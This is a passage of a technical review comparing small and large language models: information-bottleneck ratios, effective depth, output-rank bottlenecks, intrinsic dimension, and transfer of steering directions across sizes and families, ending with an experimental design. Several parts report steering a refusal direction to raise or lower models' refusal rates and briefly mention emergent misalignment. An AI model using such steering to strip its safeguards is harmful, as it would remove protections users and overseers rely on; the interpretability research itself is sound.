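$$\text{optimality}=\frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

If the activations hold 0.20 units of information about the input and 0.15 about the continuation, the ratio of the second to the first is 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean the model has kept only information that helps it predict the continuation. Because the method scales every vector to length one, this ratio is unrelated to the compression that one huge first-token vector causes in the middle layers.

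During pretraining, OLMo2 7B and 32B first gained information about the continuation, then discarded information about the input and approached a ratio of 1. OLMo2 1B completed the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from 1. It also kept more information about individual tokens, and less about their context, than the larger models did.

In the Pythia family, however, the 1.4B model compressed its representations while the 6.9B model was still expanding them late in pretraining. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 per parameter for the smaller model and 43 for the larger. OLMo2 1B was trained on 4 trillion, or thousands per parameter. Its poor compression may therefore reflect the amount of training text as well as its size.

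Conklin and colleagues also compared released models before and after post-training. The total information about the input changed little. In the Llama models, post-training consistently increased the information that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. It did the same in Gemma 3, but earlier Gemma models showed no significant pattern.

Some properties of the residual stream depend more on family than on size. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how similar a model's L layers are to one another. They averaged the CKA between layers that are k apart to get ρ(k), then combined the averages:

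$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(1-k/L)\,\rho(k)}$$

Effective depth is 1 if all L layers of a model hold the same representation and L if the representations are unrelated. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, even unrelated updates of equal size give an effective depth of only 2L/(L + 1), which serves as a reference value. For the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, the reference value is 1.88, and the model's effective depth is 1.12, or 40% lower. The 7B and 13B versions are also 40 to 41% below their reference values, while five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters are 23 to 28% below theirs. A comparison between Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2 7B would therefore show a large difference that has little to do with size.

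### The bottleneck at the output

A language model's last step is also a bottleneck, and it is narrower in small models. If W is the unembedding matrix and the matrix H holds the final hidden vectors for many contexts, each with D numbers, the logits are

$$\mathrm{Logits}=HW^\top,\qquad \mathrm{rank}(\mathrm{Logits})\le D$$

GPT-2 Small's roughly 50,000 logits can therefore vary in at most 768 independent ways. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) linked this limit to saturation, in which a small model's performance drops late in pretraining and then levels off. Models with fewer than 1,000 hidden dimensions tended to develop degenerate representations at that stage. GPT-2 Small is below this threshold and Llama-3.2-1B, with 2,048 dimensions, is above it, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

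Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that the bottleneck also slows learning. Training passes the gradient from the logits back to the hidden vector h through the same matrix:

$$\nabla_h\mathcal L=W^\top\,\nabla_{\text{logits}}\mathcal L$$

Any part of the logit gradient perpendicular to all the columns of the output matrix W is lost. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, the lost part had 95 to 99% of the gradient's length. Because the lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, the surviving part had 14 to 31% of the length (√(1 − 0.99²) to √(1 − 0.95²)), not 1 to 5%. A random 768-dimensional subspace of 50,000 dimensions would preserve about 12%, so real output matrices may preserve only slightly more of the gradient than random ones.

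No small change to the hidden vector could have produced the logit changes in the missing part, so their absence is not an error in the gradient. Training still updates W using the full logit gradient.

To separate hidden size from model size, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same layers and a width of 4,096, but with output matrices ranging in rank from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss with about a sixteenth of the training text. But a rank of 32 is far below that of any model discussed here, and between ranks of 2,048 and 4,096, the average benchmark score differed by only 0.55 points.

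Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same hidden size. When the team moved the hidden states of both models along their gradients, the loss fell almost identically. This suggests that hidden size matters more to the bottleneck than parameter count.

The main experiments concern pretraining, and fine-tuning may be affected differently. A model learning to answer "positive" or "negative" only needs to move its hidden vector along the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors, and the signal for that movement passes through W. The movement may also change other words' scores. For example, if the vectors for "positive", "negative" and "good" are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), moving the hidden vector by (1, 0) raises the score of "positive" by 1, lowers that of "negative" by 1 and raises that of "good" by 0.8.

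A model with more dimensions has more room to represent words separately, so fine-tuning it might have fewer side effects on unrelated words. The eight models would be well suited to testing this because they differ almost only in the rank of the output matrix.

### How many free dimensions fine-tuning needs

A small model may need more freedom than a large one to learn the same task. In 2021, Aghajanyan and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning models in random subspaces. For a model with N weights θ₀, the method draws a fixed random matrix P of size N × d and trains only the d numbers in z:

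$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz$$

Fine-tuning can be restricted so that it can change every weight, but only in d independent ways. The smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning is the task's intrinsic dimension for that model. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension tended to be lower for larger pretrained models.

A model with more weights need not have a higher intrinsic dimension. Suppose, for example, that a model solves a task whenever its weights satisfy k independent linear equations. A random k-dimensional subspace almost always contains a solution, whether the model has a million weights or a billion. A lower intrinsic dimension therefore suggests that pretraining has left fewer conditions to satisfy.

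But this number doesn't measure how far the weights have to move. Suppose there is one equation, and the shortest change that satisfies it has length r. Within a random subspace, the shortest solution has a length of about

$$r\sqrt{N/d}$$

With 100 million weights and 10,000 free dimensions, that is 100 times as far. Larger models can therefore need fewer free dimensions and still change at least as much during fine-tuning.

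### Directions across sizes and families

If two sizes represent a concept in corresponding ways, a map between their activations should carry a steering vector from one to the other. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, tested this with Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They ran both models on the same text and trained an affine map between their hidden states:

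$$h_{\text{9B}}\approx A\,h_{\text{2B}}+p$$

They then computed a refusal vector in the 2B model, mapped it into the 9B model and used it to steer the larger model's answers. The mapped vector worked about as well as one computed in the 9B model itself, although they tested only 15 answers at each steering strength.

A larger test with multiple-choice questions measured the logit difference between two answers in the 9B model. The results with the mapped vector correlated strongly with those from the model's own vector. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sets of results come from the same model answering the same questions. Suppose the model's logit differences on three questions are −4, 0 and 4 without steering. If one vector adds 1 to each and the other adds nothing, the correlation is still 1. Comparing the average shift with that from a random vector would be more informative.

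The mapping formula also has a problem. The paper maps a steering vector v to Av + p, but v is a difference between two average activations, so the constant should cancel:

$$(Ah_1+p)-(Ah_2+p)=A(h_1-h_2)$$

Adding p gives every mapped vector the same extra component, whichever behaviour it is meant to control.

As further support, Bello and colleagues used a linear map to predict the feature vectors of a sparse autoencoder for the 2B model from those of a sparse autoencoder for the 9B model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. The best map's error had a norm of 114, far less than for the random matrices they used as a control. But if each feature vector has length one, as is common, the whole 2B matrix has a norm of only 128, so the map leaves 79% of its squared norm unexplained. Fitting unrelated random vectors of length one with the same 3,584 predictors would leave 78%. The random matrices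 may have given larger errors because their entries were larger. The steering results are therefore better evidence for the hypothesis. Bello and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues that found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

Comparing families is harder because they use different tokenizers. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, described each direction by its cosine with the model's centred activations on each of 300 fixed prompts. Each direction becomes a list of 300 numbers, whichever model it comes from. They did this for ten contrasts, such as harmful and harmless requests, in instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Matching directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine of 0.79, but Gemma's average with these four was 0.19.

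The shared directions can also change behaviour. Kim and Han averaged the refusal directions of the other four families and reconstructed the result in Mistral-7B from its activations on the 300 prompts. The model refused more often when they added this direction than when they subtracted it, by 22 percentage points on one dataset and by 43 and 46 points on two others. A random vector had almost no effect.

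Some of the agreement between families may come from the data. The toxicity direction, for example, contrasts toxic online comments with news articles, which differ in much more than toxicity. The researchers also chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families.

A repeat of the analysis covered 11 models, including a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Directions still grouped by behaviour across model sizes, though Gemma's were separate from the other models'. The plot showing this is two-dimensional and can distort distances, so it doesn't show how much agreement changes with size. All the models were instruction-tuned, so the shared directions could come from pretraining or from similar fine-tuning data.

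Gemma's separation may partly result from a few unusually large activations. In the main measurements by Gahtan and colleagues, only Gemma-3-12B had an effective depth above its reference value, by 18%. After they scaled every token's vector to the same length, its effective depth fell below the reference, like that of the other models. Applying the same control to the Gemma 2 directions would show whether they still differ from those of other families.

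### Do small models change more?

Li and colleagues measured larger attention changes in Llama-3.2-1B than in Llama-2-7B, but the two models also come from different generations. Other results show no consistent trend. Billa's depth profiles varied with block type as well as size. Schreiber and Goldstein found more emergent misalignment in larger models. Gupta and colleagues found that the final RL stage worked differently in two models of similar size with different training recipes.

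The learning rate alone could make larger models appear to change more or less than smaller ones. The first step of the Adam optimiser changes each weight by about the learning rate η. If a neuron sums n inputs of size 1 and all the changes act in the same direction, its output shifts by nη. With η = 0.00001, the shift is about 0.008 for 768 inputs and 0.041 for 4,096, so the same learning rate can change a wider model more. Researchers often use lower rates for larger models, but lowering the rate too much would make the smaller model appear to change more.

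Prompt format can affect model families differently even before fine-tuning. When Ruscio and colleagues moved Llama-3.2-1B's special opening token to the ninth position, a strong attention sink appeared there. Qwen-2.5-3B has no such token, and its sink forms at whichever token comes first. In one Qwen head, the identity of the first token explained 91% of the variation in the main component of the head's output. Adding a chat template changes the first token and therefore what this head adds at later positions.

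The table lists the main differences that could be mistaken for an effect of size.

| Difference | How it could mislead | What would control for it |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Architecture and training recipe vary together with size | Compare sizes within one family, then repeat in another |
| Pretraining tokens | A large model may be less fully trained than a small one | Match checkpoints by total tokens and by tokens per parameter |
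| Learning rate | The same rate can have different effects at different widths | Try several rates and compare runs with equal improvement |
| Starting skill | A model that already does the task has less to learn | Choose problems on which both models start with equal accuracy |
| Prompt format | A chat template may be less familiar to one model | Use plain text for both and test the template separately |
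| Hidden size | It usually grows with the number of parameters | Include two models with the same hidden size |

The Pythia models are a good place to start because every size was trained on the same amount of data, with the same batch size and number of steps. Researchers could fine-tune Pythia-1B, 1.4B and 6.9B on addition. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same hidden size, so hidden size could not explain any difference between them. To give all three models the same starting accuracy, researchers could train each one on a range of numbers where it begins at, say, 30%.

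Matching total pretraining tokens requires only the final checkpoints. A second comparison could match tokens per parameter by pairing the finished 6.9B model with the 1.4B checkpoint at about 61 billion tokens, since both would have seen about 43 tokens per parameter. Each comparison would need several random seeds and learning rates, and would use fine-tuning checkpoints at which both models had improved by the same amount.

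The measurements should exclude the first token and its massive activation, and include patching as well as the size of the change. If small models really change more, the difference should appear under both ways of matching pretraining and in a second family such as OLMo2. If it disappears when tokens per parameter are equal, the amount of pretraining is a more likely cause than model size.
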